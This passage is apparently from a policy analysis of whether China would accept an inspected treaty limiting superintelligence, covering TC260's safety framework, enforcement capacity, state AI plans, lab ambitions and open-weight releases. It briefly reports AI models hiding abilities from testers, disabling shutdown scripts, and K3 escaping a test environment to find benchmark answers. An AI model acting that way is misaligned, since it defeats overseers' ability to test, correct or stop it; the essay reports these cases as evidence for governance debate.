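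In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 of the framework "is not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. The framework's voluntary status could change quickly. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 drafted a plan for supporting standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about nine months after that. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard that would grade AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

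A cap could plausibly appear in a grading standard. Regulators could forbid systems above a certain level of intelligence, or require approval before anyone trained one. So far, TC260 has used grades to match safeguards to risks, which would let a company build a more dangerous system if it took more precautions. A binding standard that prohibited systems above a certain grade would be much stronger evidence that the leadership is willing to accept limits than another warning in a preface.

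Version 3.0 is somewhat more international than version 2.0, which in Sheehan and Singer's view laid no groundwork for a specific agreement between countries. TC260 now wants to use the new World AI Cooperation Organization to align countries' rules and standards. It also proposes to study shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which could one day include a limit, but it has not yet proposed adopting any. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among AI's safety risks because they can cut off chips and software, so its idea of safety includes a secure supply of the hardware that a treaty would restrict.

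The people who write these warnings may also have little part in negotiating a treaty. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the CAC would concentrate on domestic regulation while the new organisation represented China abroad. In that case, the warnings would enter treaty talks only if the leadership passed them on to the negotiators.

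### Whether Beijing could enforce a limit

If China's leadership accepted limits on AI, it would still have to make Chinese companies obey them. The technology crackdown of 2020 and 2021 suggests that it could. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The following April, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had sold shares in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Investors lost heavily, and the companies could do little to resist.

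Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because China wants to lead in them. Carmakers expected the government to approve certain systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary sensors. In March of that year, three university students died in a crash while using a Xiaomi car's assisted-driving mode. The Star reported that regulators then slowed approvals, which hurt companies the state had encouraged. This shows that Beijing can put safety ahead of speed, even in an industry it favours.

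But the regulators slowed a product after a visible accident. Research on self-driving cars could continue, and the delay did not need to last decades. A limit on superintelligence would have to stop the research itself, before a disaster had shown that the limit was necessary.

The crackdown is also a poor model for routine enforcement. Chinese regulators often work through campaigns, which are severe while the leadership pays attention and then fade. Officials had begun to reassure technology companies by 2022, when the economy was weakening. A campaign could shut the largest training sites within weeks, but keeping them shut for twenty years would require regulators to keep enforcing the ban after the leaders had turned to other matters.

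*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, shows how much such a limit would require of Chinese institutions. It calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI, including a ban on AI that improves other AI. Under the plan, national regulators with adequate independence from politics would license large models, stop training runs and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. China has no such regulator. The CAC answers to the Party, and if senior leaders favoured a laboratory, CAC officials would be under pressure to overlook a missing report or a weak test.

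Local governments could be a bigger obstacle. Officials win promotion partly by bringing in investment and growth, and an AI company or data centre provides both. During China's 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. They changed their behaviour only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province could likewise protect its leading AI company by warning it of inspections or helping to write its safety reports.

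Companies can also evade rules without official help. The retailer Pinduoduo built an app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. A laboratory might evade a cap on training by buying chips on the grey market, or by training several models just below the cap and combining them into a stronger one.

China may still be able to enforce a limit despite these cases. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites, China has nearly 1,000 large language models, but only a small number of companies can afford the largest training runs. Supervising a few very large sites is easier than supervising thousands of factories. Central teams could also inspect the sites directly, as in the pollution campaign. Foreign inspectors could work alongside Chinese agencies, as they do in China's nuclear industry, even though those agencies are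 not independent. A treaty with China should probably require its regulators to be competent and open to inspection, with little emphasis on independence from the Party.

Beijing's ability to enforce a limit doesn't mean that it would want to. It could also use its control over companies, data centres and employees to keep a project secret. Strong control at home therefore makes it harder for Chinese companies to cheat against their government's wishes, but easier for the government itself to cheat.

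### Control through a treaty or a state project

The comparison between chatbots and superintelligence has another weakness. When chatbots threatened the Party's control over information, Beijing set conditions, tested the chatbots and let companies continue, rather than banning them. By analogy, it might put work on superintelligence under closer state supervision, or move it into a state-run project led by Party officials.

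The leadership also has a reason to doubt claims that a technology cannot be controlled. In 2000, US President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Beijing then succeeded, through censorship and tight control over the largest internet companies. CNA's finding that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable fits this experience. Someone who holds that view would see an "uncontrollable superintelligence" as a system run by the wrong people.

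The state's experience with the internet may be a misleading guide to AI, because it controlled the internet by controlling people. It could fine a company, dismiss an editor or arrest a user. Officials can't use these methods on a system that hides its abilities from testers and disables its own shutdown script, and a state laboratory would have this problem as much as a private one. TC260 has now described such behaviour by AI systems in an official document. If China's leaders came to believe that this behaviour would get worse as AI became more capable, they would consider a state-run project much less safe.

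Even then, American inspection under a treaty like the MIRI draft would take some control of another kind away from China's leaders. A party that dislikes outside supervision could sincerely fear superintelligent AI and still object to inspection. Because it wants control, it would then prefer a limit with weak inspection, which Washington would have little reason to trust.

A state-run project would have a drawback too, because it would give the Party no control over American AI. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. Better defences might be enough against the models he named, but probably not against a superintelligence. Beijing could try to build its own first, or it could accept limits on itself in return for limits on the United States.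 Its domestic rules don't show which it would choose, because China can't get that exchange by making rules alone.

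## What state plans and laboratories are building toward

China would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence if nobody there were trying to build it, but much more if the state had made it a national goal. Chinese planners mostly want people and companies to use AI as widely as possible. Several Chinese laboratories aim instead to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has gone further and called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

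### What the state plans ask for

People who think China intends to dominate AI usually cite the 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

The numerical targets attached to these steps measure the size of an industry, although the steps themselves may sound like a race to superintelligence. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), a team from *Qiushi*'s economics desk and a state research institute, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If both figures count the same businesses, China passed its 2030 target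 five years early without building AGI. It could also remain the leading centre of AI under a treaty that capped everyone's models. The State Council's calls for a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights of AI technology" fit less easily with a cap.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 carry more authority than a cabinet plan, and the newsletter ChinaTalk described them as one of his few direct statements on AI. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and its own high-end chips and software to "win superiority" in AI. "Superiority" here refers to China's position relative to other countries, not to superintelligence.

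Four months later, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, turned this emphasis on applications into targets. The AI Plus plan, as it is often called, aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an age of "smart society" by 2035. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how intelligent it is. China could probably meet them with models it already has, so a cap on new training would hardly threaten them.

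The *15th Five Year Plan*, for 2026 to 2030, is more ambiguous. It lists "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" among many other tasks. Most of the AI chapters concern computing centres, data, industry and public services. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

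In a Chinese plan, "exploring" is a weak commitment. The plan to 2030 sets targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind, but its clause on exploring general AI has no number or deadline. The planners also promise to "explore" rules on who owns AI-generated work, and to study the feasibility of very large computing clusters, which a country racing to AGI would need. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, says the government's 2026 work report, which sets the year's tasks, did not mention AGI.

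| Document | Main goal | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | World-leading AI industry by 2030 | Disputed wording about research | Not a stated goal |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Applications and self-reliance | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Use above 90 percent by 2030 | Not among the dated targets | Not among the dated targets |
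| Five-year plan, 2026 to 2030 | AI throughout the economy | "Exploring pathways", if the term means AGI | Not a stated goal |

### One term with two meanings

The five-year plan's term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can mean either AGI or "general-purpose" AI. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Costigan prefers "general-purpose", which describes what a system can be used for and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person. Today's chatbots are already general-purpose in this sense.

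The choice of translation can change a reader's impression. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post, called the clause "concerning". A commenter replied that the same term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably didn't mean AGI, and the writer agreed that this "changes things".

Chinese institutions use the term in both senses. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with money from the city and the science ministry, aims to build AGI in the strong sense, meaning agents with the core mental abilities of humans. A "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia, by contrast, was about applications, and more than 120 companies took part.

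The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* includes both examples and makes a detailed case that the state is pursuing AGI. On this view, wide use of AI and advanced research reinforce each other. Wide use brings growth and political support, while research gives China an AGI that no foreign country controls.

City plans are good evidence that the state is aiming for AGI. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and the national plan used almost the same wording three years later. Shanghai set out several subfields of AGI research in April 2025.

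The evidence from national policy is weaker. The Jamestown Foundation cites an industry ministry instruction about "general large models" as evidence that China is pursuing AGI, although that phrase ordinarily covers any all-purpose language model. If every such model counts as a step toward AGI, nearly any country with an AI industry is pursuing it. The foundation also finds an ambition for AGI in a speech Xi gave in 2018, though it acknowledges that he did not use the term.

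The clause in the five-year plan could still affect which laboratories get funded, whatever the planners meant by it. Another commenter on the post noted that five-year plans usually shape the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. An ambitious official therefore now has a reason to fund a laboratory with "general AI" in its name.

### How officials describe the competition

The official view of the contest with the United States is clearest in Yu Xiaohui (2026), a May article in *Qiushi* titled *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape"). Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the state bodies that founded CnAISDA. He can't commit the leadership to anything, but *Qiushi* published his analysis for officials to study.

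Yu writes that AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". As evidence, he cites his academy's count that the time between versions of the best models has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024. He thinks this is good for China, because its leading companies can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two release cycles. The gains he has in mind are economic. He quotes the Party's call to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial uses of AI, and describes businesses in which a few people manage hundreds of agents.

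Other official writers describe the contest similarly. In March 2026, *People's Daily* published a long article by Miao Wei, a former industry minister, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao wrote that China excels at going "from 1 to N", meaning that it spreads existing inventions. He called today's AI an important step toward AGI, which nobody had yet built, so he knew of the goal, but he wanted policy to serve industry first. Guo and colleagues wrote that China was moving from keeping pace with the leaders to leading, and that the country with the richest uses of AI would hold the initiative.

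Someone who expects to close any gap within weeks has little reason to fear an American lead or to make concessions for a treaty that prevents one. Recursive self-improvement could prove that expectation wrong, because a country one version behind might fall further behind with every new version. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, summarises the usual reasoning that whoever gets there first would have an unassailable lead. Yu noticed that AI was starting to improve itself and concluded that followers could catch up more easily. Four months later, TC260 said a similar trend might go beyond human control. Chinese officials have evidently not settled on one view of it.

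### What the laboratories say and have built

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company put long-term AGI ahead of profit. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relayed the remark from Yicai, a state-owned news outlet that had a transcript of the meeting.

DeepSeek had just raised its first outside money, more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to the Chinese technology account Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, and the other backers included a national investment fund for the AI industry. The fund's investment is stronger evidence of official interest in AGI than the word "exploring", but it may have had a more ordinary motive. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's V4 model performs about as well as the best foreign models, at less than one percent of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.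 A government that wants AI in every factory would want a share in DeepSeek even if it thought AGI was unrealistic.

Laboratories may also suffer for speaking openly about the contest with the United States. Days after comments on the contest widely attributed to Liang went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending a second fundraising round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The timing suggests that the two events are connected but doesn't prove it.

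Zhipu has the more detailed plan. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter that the company would put AGI research before short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists his four priorities:

- long tasks
- autonomous agents
- "fully self-training" models
- "extreme safety governance", including research on how models reach their decisions

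Nine months earlier, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a call to ban superintelligence. Wanting AGI is technically compatible with that call, but AGI and superintelligence are hard to separate in practice, because a model that trains itself up to human level might not stop improving there.

Zhipu's products are some way short of Tang's goals. In April 2026 it released GLM-5.1, which the company says can work alone on a single task for more than eight hours. Zhipu also claimed in its announcement that the model "self-evolves" as it works, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). That seems to mean the model corrects its approach during a task, which is much less than designing its own successor.

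Alibaba has stated the largest ambition. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, presented a road map on which AGI was "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal". The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's words as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but they are much better evidence of what Alibaba wants customers and investors to believe. Alibaba's AI business would make money even if nobody built a superintelligence. The company sells cloud computing and hopes that its Qwen models will become the "Android" of AI, a base on which other companies build their products. Charles Sun, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, says that it has also shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design.

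None of these companies hides its aims from the authorities. In January 2026, Tsinghua University, a state institution, and Zhipu co-hosted the AGI-Next summit, where senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Officials who thought AGI research unacceptable could easily have objected. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a Tsinghua security scholar, describes it as encouraging that Liang and Tang now discuss AGI in public along with safety testing and responsible release. Their openness makes negotiation easier, because diplomats can't easily discuss limits on a goal that nobody admits to having.

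### Chinese work on AI that improves itself

A limit on superintelligence would probably have to restrict recursive self-improvement, and Chinese developers began to talk openly about such self-improvement during 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and that there was already a practical way to achieve it. Chow reports that policymakers and investors packed the room.

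The most systematic Chinese work on the subject is a September 2026 paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Its 35 authors include researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes their five levels of self-improvement:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
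3. AI decides what a model should learn next.
4. AI decides how a model should adapt after release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and only 29 (5.9 percent) were at Level 5. They think coding is the clearest way to reach higher levels, because a program can test a change to software immediately, while experiments in medicine or robotics are slow and expensive. Sustaining gains from one generation of models to the next is still an unsolved problem.

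Zhipu's "fully self-training" model would probably belong somewhere in the middle of this ladder. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes the idea as creating new knowledge through self-play between AI systems. In self-play, copies of a model compete or set each other problems, and the results are used for further training, so the model needs fewer examples from people. Guo and colleagues saw a simpler version at a laboratory they visited, where a model got much better at difficult programming problems by criticising its own answers over many rounds without human help. In an experiment like this, AI takes over the practice but people still choose the method, so it is a long way from an AI that runs its own research.

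Even at Level 5, the 35 researchers would still have people set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases. That may not satisfy the Beijing red line on self-improvement, because a system could improve itself many times inside a laboratory before there was a release to veto. The MIRI draft's research controls would apply at every level.

American companies describe the same work partly as a danger. Under OpenAI's safety policy, for example, if its AI could fully automate AI research, the company would halt further development until it had defined suitable safeguards. The Chinese researchers present self-improvement as a milestone. This difference doesn't show that China worries less, because it comes from comparing a technical paper with a company's safety policy. American companies are pursuing self-improvement too. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that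 it was getting closer to self-improvement, while Chow described Chinese companies as only beginning to raise the subject.

### Whether China is in a race to general intelligence

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the United States start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission treated China as a rival in a race to the same goal. If the commission was right, Beijing could accept a ban only by giving up a central national ambition.

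Critics of this view reply that Beijing wants AI for its economy. Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business publication, describes the two countries as "playing distinctly different games", with the United States trying to dominate frontier technology and China using its large market and factories to spread AI quickly. Critics also point to doubts within the Party elite about spending on AI.

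The doubts about spending are weaker evidence against a push for AGI than they seem. Schaefer notes that the five-year plan restrains local officials who built data centres without considering demand or the power supply. Those officials were wasting money, and a government that badly wanted AGI would have even more reason to stop them, because each small centre uses up chips that a large training run might need.

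On the state's own aims, the 2026 record favours the critics. In a Manhattan Project, the government chooses the goal, pays for the work and sets the pace. China's national plans contain no deadline for AGI and no programme to build it, and official writers keep returning to industrial use. A secret project would not appear in published plans, but people who believe in one need other evidence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has itself shifted its emphasis. Its research paper *Two Loops* (2026) still describes a contest over AI, but one with "divergent national strategies", and examines how China's AI strategy strengthens Chinese industry.

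The commission had a better case about the laboratories. DeepSeek and Zhipu put AGI ahead of profit or sales, Alibaba names superintelligence as its ultimate goal, and public money supports at least some of this work. Some Chinese scholars also think it is too simple to say that America wants AGI and China wants applications. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) treats the two countries as taking different routes to AGI.

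China's plans also resemble American ones. Chorzempa points out that the United States' AI Action Plan and the Chinese five-year plan both describe AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use. Such language is poor evidence that China in particular would reject a limit. An observer in Beijing could quote the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" to argue that Washington would never accept one.

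A treaty would bind the laboratories whatever the planners intended, so Beijing would have to tell some of its most admired companies to give up their stated purpose. It has overruled powerful companies before, and DeepSeek and Zhipu are smaller than Alibaba was in 2020. But companies also persuaded officials to soften the draft AI rules of 2023, and they would have much more at stake in a ban.

### What low interest in superintelligence implies

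Supporters of a treaty can argue that if Beijing doesn't want superintelligence, it would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban. Opponents can argue from the same premise that a government uninterested in superintelligence probably isn't afraid of it either, and would see no reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent it. Both inferences are reasonable, and a simple model shows when each matters more.

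Let *q* be the chance, in the leaders' view, that someone will build a superintelligence if there is no treaty. Let *L* be the harm they would expect from it, whether because nobody could control it or because the United States had it first. Let *V* be what they would hope to gain from it. Let *E* be the burden the treaty would place on them even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, such as intrusive inspections and slower progress in ordinary AI. If the treaty works, it is worth accepting when *q*(*L* − *V*) > *E*.

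If *L* − *V* is 100 and *E* is 5, in whatever units the leaders use, they should accept when *q* is above 5 percent.

| Leaders' view | *q*(*L* − *V*) | Inspected treaty (*E* = 5) | Declaration without inspectors (*E* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is very unlikely (*q* = 1%) | 1 | Refuse | Accept |
| It is a real possibility (*q* = 20%) | 20 | Accept | Accept |
| China would gain more than it risks (*V* > *L*) | Below zero | Refuse | Refuse, or sign and cheat |

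Leaders who think superintelligence is very unlikely don't want to build it, but they would refuse a treaty with inspections because the danger seems too small to justify the burden. They would readily sign a declaration, so a Chinese signature on a ban without inspections could come from a government that takes superintelligence less seriously than its critics hope.

The height of the cap also affects *E*. China's planners want cheap, capable models throughout the economy, and a cap as low as the MIRI draft's would stop Chinese companies from training new models like those they use now. A cap set well above today's models would still allow most of what the planners want and would mainly restrict laboratories with larger ambitions. Beijing's focus on economic use is a reason to expect it to bargain for a high cap, though that would also leave more room for dangerous research.

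The state plans alone hardly change the estimate of how likely China is to accept an inspected limit. A government that would welcome a ban with few drawbacks is about as likely to emphasize applications as one that sees no need for a ban. It would be more useful to know why the leaders say so little about superintelligence. They may think it is far away, which makes *q* small. They may think they could control it, which makes *L* small and *V* large. Or they may worry about it in private, in which case the plans are a poor guide to their thinking.

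Advocates of limits often try to persuade Beijing that superintelligence is close. Success would raise *q*, but a leadership that expected to control the technology could respond by starting the race the commission described in 2024. The case for a treaty also depends on Beijing believing that nobody could control superintelligence. TC260's examples of models that disable their own shutdown scripts are more useful for showing this than any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

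## What the release of open-weight models shows

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu aim to build AGI, and they publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and the right hardware can run and alter the model. Supporters of limits say the Chinese government would hardly let companies give away something it regarded as a decisive weapon. Opponents say a government worried about AI would not let powerful models spread beyond anyone's control.

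### What a release puts out of reach

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Each open-weight release therefore reduces what later limits could cover. Even if a treaty signed in 2027 restricted new training, the Chinese models already downloaded would remain on hard drives around the world.

A limit on chips could still restrict the use of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes when stored at four bits each. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside declared, monitored sites, and those have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory between them. Running the full model at normal speed would probably take more chips than that. The limit would do less to restrict smaller models, or users willing to compress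 a large model further or run it slowly.

Further training is harder to control. Moonshot's October 2026 model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more training, according to Kimi's announcement. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Once K3's weights were public, any laboratory with enough chips and skill could have attempted a similar improvement.

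The MIRI draft would ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks, and a site of that size would not have to be declared. A smaller released model would therefore give someone violating the ban a useful head start.

### The releases and the gap

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In July, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified version that requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name. A developer that releases a model on such terms gives up nearly all legal control over what others do with it.

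The releases continued through 2026. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DeepSeek's recent open models include V4.1-Flash. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put its strongest model on Hugging Face in early November.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days between open and closed models. For each open model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index.

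| Model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

These figures show each model's gap at its smallest, because the gap then grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It still led Ergo, the best American open model, by about three months.

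Other estimates are larger. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of four months from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap to those private models matters more for a treaty about the most advanced systems, but outsiders can't measure it.

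### Why companies give models away

A company that can't yet sell the best model can still win users by giving away a good one. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes Chinese developers who hope to gain market share with open models and then earn money from cloud and support services. This strategy fits Alibaba's plans for Qwen especially well. If companies release open models mainly for this reason, one that caught up would start charging for its best model and give away only weaker ones.

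The shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another motive to release open-weight models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these companies struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own hardware. If this explanation is right, the releases would continue even after China caught up, as long as chips stayed scarce.

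Openness also brings influence abroad. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may view China more favorably, and that cheap open models undercut the high prices of American companies. A government that valued these effects would want releases to continue, but not necessarily of the best model. Webster notes that American companies keep even their older models closed. China could therefore hold back its strongest system and still look generous by comparison.

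Chinese companies' release practices vary too much to suggest a general state order to publish. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each keep some models closed. The state could certainly stop the releases, and some people suspect that it directs them. If it were directing them, they would probably stop across the whole industry soon after the leadership changed its mind, whether or not China had caught up.

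Some developers also release open models out of conviction. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more about culture than commerce, and that his company would not close its models. Engineers like to see others use their work, and Webster notes that open releases help start-ups attract talent and investment. A company run on convictions like Liang's would keep publishing its models even if it led the field, until it ran out of money or the government forbade it.

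Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to testing these predictions. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while three other leading American models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. Moonshot charged the same for access as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it was no longer competing only on price. It still published the weights 12 days after launch.

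Moonshot's release of its model weights counts against the idea that Chinese companies will close their models as soon as they get near the front, but doesn't refute it. Moonshot never quite led, and no Chinese company has yet had to decide whether to release the weights of the best model in the world. Moonshot also had few chips of its own, which gave it other reasons to publish.

### What companies hold back

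When Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, it kept the model closed and sold access through its cloud. ByteDance's main Doubao models are closed too. Both companies have large cloud businesses and many paying customers, so they have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed. They also need the publicity from open releases less than Moonshot or DeepSeek do. Their behaviour supports the prediction that companies release fewer open models once they can earn more by selling access.

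According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for safety, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks in the software-flaw test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

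Moonshot made a real but small sacrifice, since the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Its standard also loosens as open models improve. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro could be very good at hacking without exceeding what open models could already do. If every developer judges its model against the last release, each release will make the next one easier to justify.

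### Safety tests of released models

Moonshot's hacking test is one of the more informative safety results from a Chinese developer, because it compares the released model with a more dangerous version. But it measures how much the model could help an attacker, not whether the model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. Danger from a model's own behavior is no longer remote for open models. Constantin reports that in August 2026, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

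In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek published safety results for the model in a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that a separate risk-control system raised it considerably. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but people who download R1 can leave it out. They can also train away refusals built into the model. The most relevant test of an open model is therefore what it can do after a determined user has removed its safeguards, and a good score on the unaltered version is little evidence of that.

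Some Chinese companies argue that openness improves security because more people can find weaknesses and develop fixes, according to Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, a summary of a New York Times story. The engineers who used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on Hugging Face are a fair example. The argument is strongest for flaws that someone can patch, but it is much weaker for a dangerous ability, because the developer can't remove it from copies of the weights that people already have.

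### How the state treats openness

Chinese officials supported openness before today's chatbots existed. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster traces the phrase to the State Council's 2017 plan, whose drafters could not have known that companies would later publish powerful language models. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance also promoted open-source cooperation.

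Beijing's support for open models comes with warnings. TC260 treated their misuse as a risk in its 2025 framework, and Xi followed his remark on openness with a call for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has embraced open models but hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control.

In 2026 officials began to work on that balance. In May, Chinese legal experts met to discuss regulating open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised their proposals. Under the proposals, developers of basic tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China. The scheme would place real limits on open models, but it came from a roundtable and has no legal force.

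*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. People familiar with the talks said the ministry and the companies discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. Officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese software. These are worries about national advantage and cyberattacks, which a government can have without fearing superintelligence.

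On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November. They also required exporters to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, including the recipient, destination and intended use.

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
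| Exporting AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting a model trained on "core" national data | Banned |
| Exporting a model trained on "important" data | Restricted |
| Exporting AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Exempt |
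| Selling foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the rules |

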